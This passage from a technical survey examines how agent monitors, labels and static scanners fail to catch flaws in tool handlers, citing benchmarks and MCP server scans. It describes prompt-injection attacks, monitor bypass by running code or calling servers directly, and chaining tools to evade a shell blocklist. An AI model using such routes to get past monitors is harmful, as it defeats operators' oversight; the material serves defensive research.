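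Once the attacker's code is running, the labels offer little protection because the code can do further damage without making another tool call for the monitor to check. If the monitor runs in the agent's process, the code may be able to alter the monitor as well.

Someone who had read the handler would have labeled the calculator EXECUTE and HIGH. SEAgent would then block even simple sums after the agent had visited a web page. Removing the `eval` would be better than relying on the label.

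Correct labels on `fetch_page` can still fail to prevent server-side request forgery. The tool reads external pages, and its sensitivity is LOW when those pages are public. If a hostile page causes the model to fetch an internal address, the monitor receives another READ call with LOW sensitivity and allows it.

The result then has the wrong labels. An internal page full of credentials comes back as GENERAL, like any public page. SEAgent would still stop the agent from emailing the contents, because they came from an external, unfiltered tool. But it wouldn't stop the model from putting them in the address of another fetch, which is also a READ with LOW sensitivity.

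A key in the source code never appears in the monitor's graph. A stranger can copy it from the public repository without running the agent, so the monitor has no call to allow or refuse. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that a scan of OpenClaw produced 65 findings after automatic sorting. Of these, 58 concerned exposed credentials, including hard-coded secrets, though about half of the 65 still needed a manual check. Labels could restrict what the agent does with a key that a tool prints, but only if someone had expected the tool's output to contain a secret. RTBAS would treat a key in an unlabeled part of the output as public.

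An attacker can also avoid the monitor. Doshi and colleagues want to intercept every tool call so that the agent can't bypass the rules, but an outsider who calls an open MCP server directly never goes through the agent. Langflow's code-checking endpoint was not a tool, so there would have been no reason for a tool-call monitor to cover it.

APPA can run at a gateway in front of the MCP servers, where it monitors every client that connects through the gateway. This closes the gap if network configuration and authentication make the servers refuse all other connections.

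### What the designers assume about tools

The researchers state this limitation, usually in a section on assumptions. Ji and colleagues' first assumption is "Tools are provided by a trusted SDK" (software development kit). But trusting the supplier does little to guard against mistakes. Semantic Kernel came from Microsoft, and its hotel-search and file-copying flaws were accidents.

Zhong and colleagues write, "Internally, tools must also comply with the defined information flow policy." In their example, one tool sends private messages and another returns sent messages as public data, so an agent could make private text public by sending it to the user and reading it back. The attacker in their threat model can influence what a tool reads, but can't change its code or compromise the tool itself. A crafted path that takes over a file-writing handler does compromise the tool, so RTBAS doesn't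 guarantee protection against it.

Two other designs make similar exclusions. APPA puts "malformed external tool implementations" outside its formal scope. In *AGENTARMOR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that turns a record of the agent's steps into a graph and checks the flow of data through it. They assume that "tools behave according to their specified semantics".

A mathematical proof still depends on the assumption that a tool's code does what it is supposed to do. Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of a calendar agent and had software check every sequence of steps up to a certain length. With their policies in place, no sequence leaked private data. But the model defines what `send_email` does, so the result applies to a real email tool only if its code does the same.

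This division of work is sensible, since one program can hardly defend against every kind of attack. But if an operator puts such a monitor in front of unaudited tools, the monitor's guarantees rest on a condition that nobody has checked.

### What the benchmarks test

Most of these systems perform very well against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, 39% of attacks succeeded against Ji and colleagues' unprotected agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. Zhong and colleagues report that, across 629 attack cases from the same benchmark, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Against AgentArmor, 3% of attacks succeeded.

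An attack in AgentDojo succeeds if hostile text gets the agent to misuse a tool that works as described, for example by sending money to the wrong person. The benchmark therefore measures whether a monitor can stop harmful calls to sound tools. An attack on a flawed handler, however, can use a call that looks routine, such as writing a file or adding two numbers.

Ji and colleagues' multi-agent benchmark is even less relevant to this question, because a language model simulates the tools, so there is no handler code that could contain a flaw. The researchers also left the labels and policies out of that test and measured only how well and how fast the agents worked.

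Zhong and colleagues describe one failure that does involve labels, in which RTBAS missed an injection in user-written text because the text was labeled as trusted. They conclude that the guarantees are "only as good as the labels provided and the policies enforced".

None of these papers tests its monitor against tools with flawed handlers, and no other study that does so has been found. The claim that labels miss such flaws therefore rests on the reasoning above and on the designers' assumptions. An experiment could hardly show the monitor treating two tools with identical labels differently, because the monitor applies fixed rules to the same input. But a researcher could measure how often ordinary policies happen to keep hostile text away from a flawed tool by planting flaws in AgentDojo's tools and counting the attacks that get through.

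### A scanner that judged servers by their descriptions

Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested a Cisco scanner that looks for suspicious tool descriptions and security policy violations, and uses a language model to judge the descriptions and other information about the server. They ran it on 130 MCP servers with known flaws, such as command injection and SSRF, that let an attacker's data reach a sink without a guard, and on 130 servers in which two experts had found no exploitable flaw of this type.

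| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable servers | 35 | 95 |
| Benign servers | 32 | 98 |

The scanner missed 73% of the vulnerable servers. It flagged 27% of them and 25% of the others, a gap of only three servers that could easily be chance, so in this test a flag was very weak evidence that a server was vulnerable.

Sun and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to the scanner's reliance on descriptions. It flagged harmless servers because their tools were powerful, and it missed real flaws because they lay in the path from an argument to a sink. A description can show that a tool deletes files or contacts websites, but it rarely shows whether the developer quoted a filename.

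The researchers were comparing Cisco's scanner with their own, which had found 67 of the test's 130 vulnerable servers by analyzing code. The other 63 came from public CVE records. Including the 67 may have favored flaws that are hard to spot from outside.

A scanner checks a whole server in advance, while an access-control monitor checks one call at a time and can take into account what the agent has just read. But SEAgent's labels came from much the same information that a scanner uses, and a policy can't make up for a fact missing from the labels.

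### What strict rules can stop, and what they cost

A sufficiently strict monitor can protect flawed tools without detecting the flaws. If untrusted text can never influence a tool call, it can't reach `eval` or a shell through that call. But people use agents largely to read text and act on it, and such a monitor would block this whenever the text is untrusted.

In RTBAS's test without attacks, the agent completed only 33% or 22% of the Slack tasks, depending on how the system estimated which text mattered. Both figures were less than half its average across all tasks. Many of the Slack tasks require the agent to read an untrusted website and use its contents. The test blocked every suspicious call, whereas a real user could have approved some of them. But a user who sees a request to write a file can't tell from the request that the handler will pass the path to a shell.

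SEAgent raised few false alarms. In one benchmark it raised only two, both for tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling the Wikipedia tool as TRUSTED in practice. That would prevent the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let text written by strangers reach more sensitive tools.

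CaMeL, another design, keeps untrusted text away from planning. One model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't call tools, processes the untrusted text. Ji and colleagues still got hostile text into a tool call's argument. In the test, a homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. The plan was correct, but an instruction in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. An attacker who controls one argument can usually exploit a flawed handler.

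APPA lets an agent read untrusted text without losing access to other tools. The agent creates a temporary copy of itself, which reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. The text may mislead the copy into choosing the wrong option, but the copy can't return a shell command unless the developer put one on the list. This would protect even a badly written handler if a short list of answers is enough for the task. It isn't enough when the agent has to copy a filename or web address from the page. In the researchers' tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs, and the agent completed 64% to 91% of its tasks.

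### Rules about arguments

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks where each sensitive argument comes from. Before the task begins, a separate model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tools and the permitted sources for their arguments. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the recipient must come from that bill. A payment to an account named in another message fails the check, even if the tool and the amount are the same.

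In one benchmark, removing the argument checks raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 5.1% to 24.0%. In a separate test, permission based on the tool alone let through about 89% of unauthorized calls, while the full set of rules let through 1.75%. Checking the source of the arguments accounted for little of that drop, lowering the figure only from 89% to 81%. Most of it came from rules on when the agent may use a tool and how many times, because most of the unauthorized calls broke one of those rules.

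These tests again used hijacked agents rather than flawed handlers, but the method should help with both. It would reject a file path from a web page if the path was supposed to come from the user. However, it checks a value's origin but not its contents. If whoever wrote the bill put SQL in the recipient's name, the name would still come from the right place, and a payment tool that pastes names into its database queries would run the SQL.

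An operator could catch that case with a rule on the form of an argument, applied outside the handler that lacks the check. For example, allowing only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks in paths would block shell syntax before it reached a tool like bytebot's. Such rules work less well for web addresses, where an egress proxy is the better check.

Another advantage of sandboxes and egress limits is that they restrict what the code can do regardless of its label. Bytebot's container, for example, confines an attacker who exploits the file-writing tool, unless the attacker can escape it. But it doesn't protect the files inside it or any accounts the agent has logged in to there.

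### Labels that depend on the code

AgentArmor's registry partly describes what happens inside each tool by recording how data moves through it, including effects that don't appear in the output. For example, the entry for `git_clone`, which copies a code repository, records that the address passed to the tool leads to a new folder on the machine, so a label can follow the data into that folder. This helps with the flaws discussed here only if the entry matches the actual code, so the entry for a file-writing tool that uses the shell would have to record that use.

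Doshi and colleagues suggest that developers may eventually be able to verify some labels against the implementation. Agent Audit, designed by Zhang and colleagues, can already do part of this. It is designed to read both the tool code and the configuration files for MCP servers, and to check the configuration files for exposed credentials and overly broad permissions. It can run automatically whenever a developer changes the project and report only new findings. This matters for labels because an update can add a shell call to a handler without changing the handler's description.

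A scanner could flag any tool labeled LOW whose handler calls `eval`. It would have a harder time distinguishing a shell call that quotes its input from one that doesn't, because both tools run a shell and would get the same label. Distinguishing them requires taint analysis, and the label is then only as reliable as that analysis.

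## How many known flaws do static analysers catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

In tests on agent code with known flaws, widely used scanners running their standard rules caught 14% to 30% of the flaws. Rules written for agents caught two thirds or more. But when researchers ran such rules on a live agent project and checked a sample of the alarms, about one in eight was correct.

### Matching patterns and following data

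Suppose a developer moves the shell call of the earlier line counter into a helper function:

```python
def run(command: str) -> str:
    return subprocess.getoutput(command)

@tool
def count_lines(filename: str) -> str:
    """Count the lines in a text file."""
    return run("wc -l -- " + filename)                # Flawed
    # Repaired: return run("wc -l -- " + shlex.quote(filename))
```

Semgrep, which covers many languages, and Bandit, which covers Python, mainly match patterns. They parse the code into a syntax tree and compare its parts with a library of templates. A typical template matches any shell call whose argument isn't fixed text. Here it would match the line inside `run` even after the repair, because the repair changes a different line.

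CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, stores the parts of a program and their relations in a database that people can query. A data-flow query does taint analysis and can trace `filename` into `run`. If the query's list of guards includes `shlex.quote`, it reports the flawed version but not the repaired one.

The two kinds of tool overlap. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) used 170 Semgrep rules in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, and 29 of them trace data, though only within a single file. A CodeQL query can also be written to look only at names.

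### Why rules for web applications miss agent code

A data-flow query works only if its lists fit the program. Standard source lists consist largely of web requests, but the argument to `count_lines` comes from a model. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* that CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's reply as a source, so they miss any path that runs through the model.

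Xu and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, marking every reply as untrusted, on 353 pairs. Each pair consisted of a value that a program inserts into a prompt and a dangerous operation later in the program. Reviewers judged that an attacker's text could get from the prompt to the operation in 110 pairs. Marking every reply as untrusted found all 110 but raised 243 false alarms, a precision of 31%.

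The difficulty is that a model may copy an input value into a shell command or ignore it, depending on the prompt. Xu and colleagues' own system, PRISM, uses language models to classify what happens to each value. It drops values that leave no trace in the reply and has a model examine the code for the rest. In its best configuration, PRISM found 94% of the dangerous pairs with a precision of 73%.

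A scanner also has to identify which functions a model can call. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined 200 MCP servers. Of the 100 written in Python, 54 declare their tools directly, much as `@tool` does above. Of the 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript, 44 send every call through a general request handler that picks the tool by name, and a scanner that can't analyze this handler can't trace where the model's arguments go. Hou and colleagues built MCP-BiFlow, an analyzer that recovers these connections and follows values between functions. It found 30 of 32 confirmed MCP flaws, far more than CodeQL, Semgrep or Snyk Code, a commercial scanner.

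Each project also names its own guard functions. Standard rules can't recognize helpers such as `sanitizePromptText` or `redactUrl`, so they may report safe code. Adding these names to a list of accepted guards can cause the rules to miss real flaws. The fetch-mcp server, whose redirect flaw was described earlier, calls `is_ip_private` before each request, so a rule that accepted this function as a guard would have missed the flaw.

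GitHub has begun to add rules for AI software. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026) introduced a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that reports user data flowing into a system prompt. According to GitHub's *System prompt injection*, the query also covers tool descriptions. It treats the prompt as the sink and doesn't follow the model's reply into a tool handler, where the hotel finder's flaw was.

Standard rules also miss many flaws in web applications, so the mismatch with web rules is probably only part of the explanation. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) used BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write web backends and testers try to exploit them. Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by one DeepSeek model, which is slightly better than its results on agent code.

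### Agent Audit and its benchmark

Agent Audit, the Python scanner from earlier sections, first finds the tools, recognizing 12 ways of declaring one in LangChain, CrewAI and custom frameworks. Its taint analysis then marks the sources in a function, builds a graph of how values move through it, looks for guards, and searches the graph for a path to a sink.

The scanner classifies each finding by its final confidence. A finding at 0.92 or above is serious enough to block a release, one from 0.60 is a warning, and one from 0.30 is only information. A finding in a tool handler starts at 0.90, so it is a warning unless something else raises its confidence.

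The split line counter shows the drawback of stopping the analysis at function boundaries. The shell call is in `run`, which is not a tool, so under these rules the finding starts at 0.55 and ends up classed as information. The repaired version would also get 0.55, because the quoting happens in the other function.

Zhang and colleagues compared Agent Audit with Semgrep and Bandit on a benchmark of 22 code samples containing 42 flaws:

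| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms | Reported recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 | 95.2% |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 | 23.8% |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 | 29.7% |

Bandit's row adds up to 37 flaws instead of 42, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Measured against all 42, Bandit's recall would be 26.2%.

Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from files that the other two scanners hardly examine. Ten of the flaws are in MCP configurations, where Semgrep found none, and 12 are exposed credentials, of which it found one. If those groups don't overlap, Semgrep's standard rules found 9 of the remaining 20, which are flaws in the code itself. That is a much higher share than they found overall.

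Agent Audit's developers also built the benchmark, and they chose samples containing the flaws they had written the rules to catch, so a high score was likely. The 87% precision is even less likely to hold in real projects. The samples average nearly two flaws each, whereas real projects consist mostly of sound code, which gives the tool more opportunities to raise false alarms. All six false alarms came from the rules for MCP configurations.

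### ClawAudit's rules for OpenClaw

ClawAudit comes from a different team, the Zhang and colleagues who collected the 446 OpenClaw advisories. To get a principled list of things to look for, they started from STRIDE, a scheme that sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

They drew a data-flow diagram of OpenClaw and marked the three boundaries where user input enters, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary they identified what an attacker could send across, which powerful operation came next, and which component stood between them. They left out repudiation, which concerns audit logs, and most denial of service, which shows up only when a program runs. They split tampering into two categories because text that corrupts a prompt and an argument that corrupts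 a command pass through different code.

| Category | Example of a flaw | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt handling | A folder's name enters the system prompt unchecked | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | An argument becomes part of a shell command | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | A symbolic link leads out of the permitted folder | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | A tool fetches an internal address | 13 | 7 |
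| Authentication and authorization | A handler never checks who is calling | 9 | 4 |

Three more Semgrep rules, for scripts injected into web pages, bring the totals to 47 rules and 30 queries.

Many of these rules look for a risky operation with no guard nearby, and they recognize both by name. One CodeQL query reports a call to `path.join`, which builds a file path, if an argument's name contains a word such as `user`, `filename` or `target`. It stays silent if the same function calls anything on a short list that includes `startsWith` and `realpath`. Two invented functions show how this can go wrong:

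```typescript
function reportFolder(root: string) {
  const targetDir = "reports";
  return path.join(root, targetDir);       // Reported, but the name is fixed
}

function noteFile(root: string, filename: string) {
  if (filename.startsWith("#")) return null;
  return path.join(root, filename);        // Flawed, but not reported
}
```

The `startsWith` call in `noteFile` has nothing to do with folders, but it silences the query anyway. (The repair is to resolve the full path, including any links, and check that the result is still inside `root`.)

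The split at April 1, 2026 served to test the rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote them from the 229 earlier advisories and collected the other 217 only after the rules were final. For each advisory they scanned the files that the repair changed, in the version just before the repair. ClawAudit's rules ran on top of the standard ones:

| Rules | Found before April 1 (229) | Found from April 1 (217) |
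| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep, standard | 58 (25.3%) | 47 (21.7%) |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 150 (65.5%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL, standard | 28 (12.2%) | 30 (13.8%) |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 181 (79.0%) | 163 (75.1%) |

The two standard sets together found 68 of the 217 later advisories, and only nine of these were found by both. Running a second general-purpose scanner therefore catches a fair number of additional flaws.

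Recall barely changes between the columns, so the rules catch more than the flaws in the advisories they were based on. But the later flaws come from the same project, with the same programmers and naming habits. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on similar agents, but they haven't tested this.

For SSRF and command injection the numbers are small:

| Class and period | Semgrep, standard | With ClawAudit | CodeQL, standard | With ClawAudit |
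| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSRF, all 20 | 25% | 75% | 10% | 80% |
| SSRF, later 7 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 86% |
| Command injection, all 30 | 43% | 73% | 20% | 80% |
| Command injection, later 10 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The new rules' detection rate fell most for command injection. CodeQL with ClawAudit's queries found 18 of the 20 earlier flaws but only 6 of the 10 later ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to two queries that matched only a narrower form of shell call than the later code used.

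The test also put standard CodeQL at some disadvantage. It included only the files that the repair had changed, which averaged less than 30 kilobytes per advisory. CodeQL's main strength is following a value across a whole program, and most of the program was missing. Its 13.8% may therefore understate what it would find in the complete repository.

### Would the rule still fire after the repair?

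ClawAudit counts an advisory as found if a scanner reports anything in any file that the repair changed, even if the report concerns a different line and a different problem. All of these recall figures may therefore be too high, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They chose this method because repairs often restructure a function or move a check elsewhere, and exact line matching would then miss correct reports.

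Some hits could be luck. On the complete OpenClaw repository, ClawAudit's rules produced roughly one finding for every four or five files. If each file independently had a 20% chance of containing a finding, a repair that touches three files would count as found by luck 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The real figure could be lower if findings cluster in a few files, or higher because files with security flaws tend to contain a lot of risky-looking code.

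The natural control is to scan the same files again after the repair. If a finding disappears, it was probably related to the flaw. If it remains, the rule either was reporting something else or can't detect the repair. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they list that as a limitation.

Tang and colleagues, two of whom were on the ClawAudit team, later ran this kind of control on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. They tested seven configurations of CodeQL, Semgrep and a third analyzer, Infer, again counting any security finding in the changed files. They then measured how often a vulnerable snapshot had more findings than a repaired one, counting ties as half. The overall results ranged from 49.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

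For example, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in a vulnerable version of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic. The warning was in a file that a 2023 security fix later changed, so the vulnerability counted as detected. But the fix made the program reject an empty header and did not change the line CodeQL had flagged. The same warning appeared in the repaired version, seven lines further down.

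*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* reports a similar result for AI-written programs, where code flagged by a static analyser was barely more likely than chance to be insecure.

ClawAudit might do better, because many of its rules are based on what repairs added. A rule that looks for a missing check should stop raising an alarm once the check is there. The C and C++ results come from general-purpose rules and from languages with different typical flaws. Still, they show that a scanner can score well under this kind of matching without distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code. Until someone scans the repaired OpenClaw files, 66.8% and 75.1% are best read as upper estimates.

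Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on six OpenClaw flaws that an attacker exploits through the model, using the code before and after each repair. PRISM flagged all six vulnerable versions and none of the repaired ones. A language model given the same code without PRISM's classification found four of the six flaws and raised one false alarm. The sample is small because these were the only flaws in the project's closed prompt-injection reports that the researchers could still reproduce with the models they tried.

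### Thousands of alarms on a live project

To test ClawAudit on current code as well as on old flaws, Zhang and colleagues ran both versions on all of OpenClaw as it stood on June 5, 2026. The repository had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Excluding test code, the Semgrep version produced 3,473 findings and the CodeQL version 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each version, and 3 in each sample (12%) were correct.

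At ten minutes per finding, which is optimistic for unfamiliar code, reviewing the Semgrep list alone would take about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Reaching one correct report would take about 80 minutes, or eight findings. The reviewer counted a report as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, without checking whether an attacker could exploit it.

A sample of 25 gives only a rough estimate of how many findings are correct. With 3 correct out of 25, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%, or about 100 to 1,100 of the 3,473 Semgrep findings.

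Even this interval assumes a simple random sample, but the researchers spread their sample across the rules that had fired, which gave rarely triggered rules more weight than their share of the findings. The six correct reports came from six different narrow rules, such as one for error messages that include a stack trace and one for sandboxes that are off by default. The rules with the most findings produced no correct reports. A simple random sample might well have given a result below 12%.

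Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to variable names. Variables called `user` or `target` often hold trusted values, such as an operator's setting or one of a few fixed options. Guards are also often in helper functions that the rules don't recognize. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the narrow rules first and filtering the broad rules' results with further analysis.

The Semgrep rule `path-boundary-startswith-only` is one of the useful narrow rules. Judging by its name, it reports code that relies on `startsWith` alone to keep a path inside a folder. ClawAudit's own `path.join` query treats that call as a sufficient guard.

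Scanners for agent software can raise fewer false alarms than this. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents SCAN-MCP, which locates the handler behind each MCP tool, extracts the relevant code and has a reasoning model assess it. Manual checks confirmed 124 of its 150 findings in a test sample, a precision of 83%. SCAN-MCP's checks differ too much from ClawAudit's for a direct comparison, but interpreting the code appears to remove many of the false alarms that come from relying on names alone.

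### Queries that never finished

In the live scan, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries also didn't finish within four hours each on a machine with 64 processor cores. The unfinished queries included those for command injection and SSRF, two of the most important vulnerability classes in agent code, so CodeQL's standard queries produced no results for either on the complete repository.

This doesn't explain the low recall on the advisories, because every scan of those small sets of files finished within an hour. But it leaves an auditor to choose between scanning a few files, where the data-flow queries finish but have little data to follow, and scanning the whole repository, where they have the data but may not finish. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paths through an agent are longer and more complicated than the query writers expected, but they don't claim that the queries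 fail on large projects in general. ClawAudit's own queries all finished within minutes, since most of them look at one function at a time.

Scanners don't always make such failures obvious. In the C and C++ study, Semgrep reported success on every run, but 79% of the cases had messages about code it couldn't parse or rules that timed out. An auditor who gets a clean result should read the log before trusting that result, and should list any unfinished queries as checks not completed.

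### Flaws with no shape in the code

ClawAudit's rules did best on mistakes that look much the same each time, such as opening a path without first checking where a symbolic link goes. Standard Semgrep found none of the 15 flaws in which such a link led the agent to a file it shouldn't touch, and standard CodeQL found three. With ClawAudit's rules, each tool found 13.

An incomplete denylist gives an analyser nothing like this to look for. The first guard for `fetch_page` was valid code with the check in the right place, but its denylist left out a private range. Only someone who knew which ranges belong on the list could notice the omission.

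ClawAudit nonetheless counts 8 of the 16 incomplete denylists as found with CodeQL and 6 with Semgrep. A few of these lists may have had some visible feature that set them apart. But if vulnerable and correct lists look alike, as Zhang and colleagues argue, many of these matches must be warnings about something else in the same file. That would fit the estimate above of how often a match could occur by chance.

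A scanner can find an entry missing from a blocklist if someone supplies the complete list. This is feasible for internet addresses because public standards define the special ranges. In July 2026 GitHub added an experimental query for SSRF guards that block private IPv4 addresses but not the same addresses wrapped in an IPv6 form. Attackers could use a similar gap in auth-fetch-mcp. No comparable standard defines which shell commands to forbid, and the right list depends on the shell and the programs installed on the machine.

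Authorization flaws can be just as hard to detect. Suppose a handler loads a conversation by its number and returns it. This is a flaw only if the developers meant conversations to be private, since any user could then read everyone else's, and the handler's code doesn't show what they intended. Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring such intentions from the rest of the project. If nearly every other handler checks that a conversation belongs to the caller before loading it, a scanner could report the one that doesn't.

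## What have scans of many repositories found, and how many findings can be exploited?

Scans that count alerts flag most agent projects, but scans that count only flaws they have triggered find far fewer. One scan of MCP servers raised alerts in 86% of them. Another scan, which counted a flaw only after an attack on it had a visible effect, found about one for every 376 repositories.

An *alert* means that code matched a scanner's rule. A *confirmed flaw* means that someone ran the code with hostile input and saw the harmful effect. *Agent Smith in Action* defines a level between these two, for reports that contain a specific predicted effect, such as a new file or an unexpected program, and an outline of a test for it.

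### 617 alerts in six agent projects

*Auditable Agents* presents a scan of six prominent open-source projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, Generative Agents and MLAgentBench. Agent Audit, the Python scanner from earlier sections, raised 617 alerts, sorted here by OWASP's categories of risk for agents:

| Category | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misuse | 397 | 64% |
| Goal hijacking | 72 | 12% |
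| Communication between agents | 66 | 11% |
| Code execution | 37 | 6% |
| Exposed credentials | 27 | 4% |
| Rogue agents | 12 | 2% |
| Two smaller categories | 6 | 1% |

The tool misuse alerts concern tools that accept input from a model without checking it, which can lead to injection, leaked data or unwanted commands. A shell command built from a model's text could therefore fall under tool misuse as well as code execution, so the table doesn't show how many alerts concern code injection or SSRF.

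The scanner rated 269 of the alerts critical but put only 134 alerts in its highest confidence tier, so at least 135 of the critical alerts, about half, had lower confidence.

*Auditable Agents* treats the scan results as a lower bound on the problems in public agent code. That would be right if nearly all the alerts were real, but the paper reports no manual check of them. Some of the projects, such as CodeAct, are designed to let a model write and run code, so an alert about code execution in them may flag intended behavior.

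### OpenClaw, from 680 alerts to 65

In the same paper, Agent Audit raised 680 alerts on OpenClaw, and an automated second step classified 615 of them (90%) as likely false alarms. Most of those 615 alerts concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately grants to extensions because it trusts the plugins a user installs. The paper doesn't report whether the 617 alerts in the six projects were filtered the same way.

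Of the 65 that remained, the automated step marked 31 as confirmed and left 34 for a person to check. "Confirmed" overstates the evidence, since the paper describes no attempt to exploit any of them.

Some of the 58 alerts about credentials concern direct access to the Mac's password store, or a setting that gives a program administrator rights without a password, rather than secrets in the source code. *Auditable Agents* attributes these to OpenClaw's design as a personal assistant that works with the system's stored credentials. The other seven alerts concern code execution, including programs that extensions start outside a sandbox and a skill that downloads a script and runs it immediately.

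OpenClaw's maintainers have published hundreds of advisories, most often for authorization bypass, but none of Agent Audit's 65 alerts are in that class. The short list of alerts is therefore not evidence that OpenClaw has few flaws. Agent Audit's taint analysis is for Python and OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, so the scanner probably couldn't trace data through most of the program.

### Alerts in 86% of popular MCP servers

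Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scanned 222 Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. They used CodeQL and Joern, another tool that searches a graph of the code, and ran Cisco's MCP scanner on some of the servers. They found weaknesses in 191 servers (86%), with 15,962 alerts in total, or about 84 per affected server.

| Weakness | Share of alerts | Servers affected (of 222) |
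| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 30.4% | 154 (69%) |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | 15.9% | 123 (55%) |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 15.3% | 129 (58%) |
| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | 7.4% | Not given |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 6.7% | Not given |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Not given | 82 (37%) |

This ranking is very different from the one for published flaws, where command injection made up half of the MCP server flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. The 11 weakness types that Kumar and colleagues assign to tools, which include command, code and SQL injection, together account for 9.9% of the alerts. The ten types other than SQL injection account for only about 3% of the alerts.

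One reason may be that it's easy to flag a missing check but hard to tell whether it matters. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine and take calls only from the agent that started them. The operating system keeps outsiders away from such a server, so the lack of a login often isn't a flaw. Kumar and colleagues treat every client as untrusted, which makes sense for a server on the internet but exaggerates the danger for a local one.

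The accuracy of the alerts is also unknown. A language model drafted the 54 Joern queries, and the researchers had it revise them until they ran without errors, but such queries can still flag safe code as vulnerable. Kumar and colleagues sent the maintainers exploits along with their reports, but they don't say how many of the 15,962 alerts they exploited.

They also describe "exploit chains", in which one weakness helps an attacker reach another. As evidence, they note that 87% of the servers with a tool weakness also had a protocol weakness. But missing authorization counts as a protocol weakness, and 154 of the 191 affected servers (81%) had it, so at least 81% of all affected servers had a protocol weakness. The 87% overlap is therefore weak evidence that the weaknesses work together.

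### What happens when people check the reports

Oliveira and Fiser, working for the security company Trend Micro, analyzed more than 19,000 MCP server repositories. In *Hunt Them All*, they concluded that 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI identified were "genuinely exploitable".

ThreatCluster's repost, *Hunt Them All*, describes one round of the work. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 2,287 randomly chosen findings and flagged 438, which people then reviewed. The 4.1% that were exploitable could be a share of either group, which would mean about 94 of the 2,287 findings or about 18 of the 438.

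*Agent Smith in Action* reports a far higher rate for SCAN-MCP, at 83% precision. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, or 2.7 per server. To measure precision, the researchers chose 100 servers with a mix of languages and marketplaces and tried to reproduce 150 of the reports in a sandbox.

SCAN-MCP filters its results before reporting them, which helps explain the higher rate. Precision fell in a test without some of the filters. The two studies may also define "exploitable" differently. For SCAN-MCP, an analyst only had to reproduce the effect in a sandbox, not show that an attacker could get an agent to make the same calls.

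The 83% may not hold for all 27,123 reports, because reports involving more than one tool make up 31% of the total but only 13% of the sample.

### Flaws that need two tools

Those reports concern combinations of tools that a scan of one tool at a time would miss. In one example, a server has a shell tool that blocks certain commands and another that writes files. An attacker could have the agent write a blocked command into a script and then run the script. The shell tool would allow this because it checks the text of the command it receives, which no longer contains the blocked command.

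Neither function calls the other, so an ordinary data-flow query has no path in the code to follow between them. The model connects them by using one tool after the other. To look for such connections, SCAN-MCP records what each tool reads and produces, then builds a graph of which tools could supply input to others.

The researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 sampled reports of this kind. As a control, they ran only the last tool in each of the 19 chains, and the harmful effect never occurred. These results are much better evidence of a chain than two weaknesses in the same repository.

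*ChainFuzzer* (Wu and Nan, 2026) studies the same problem in agents generally. One tool may save data that another uses much later, so testers who try each tool separately can miss the flaw. In the shell example, blocking more commands wouldn't help, because the dangerous text is in the file. A sandbox around both tools would at least limit what the script can do.

### How VIPER-MCP confirms a flaw

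Before researchers turned to MCP servers, they had begun to automate the work of confirming that findings can be exploited. An early tool, LLMSmith (2023), searched agent frameworks for ways a prompt could lead to code execution. AgentFuzz, from the 2025 paper *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, tests whether a prompt to an agent can reach a dangerous operation in the agent's code.

Sun and colleagues do something similar for MCP servers with VIPER-MCP, the system that found the file-writing flaw in bytebot. It works in five steps:

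1. **Trace the data.** CodeQL taint queries start from a tool's arguments and look for command injection, SSRF and path traversal. They cover 93 sink functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python.
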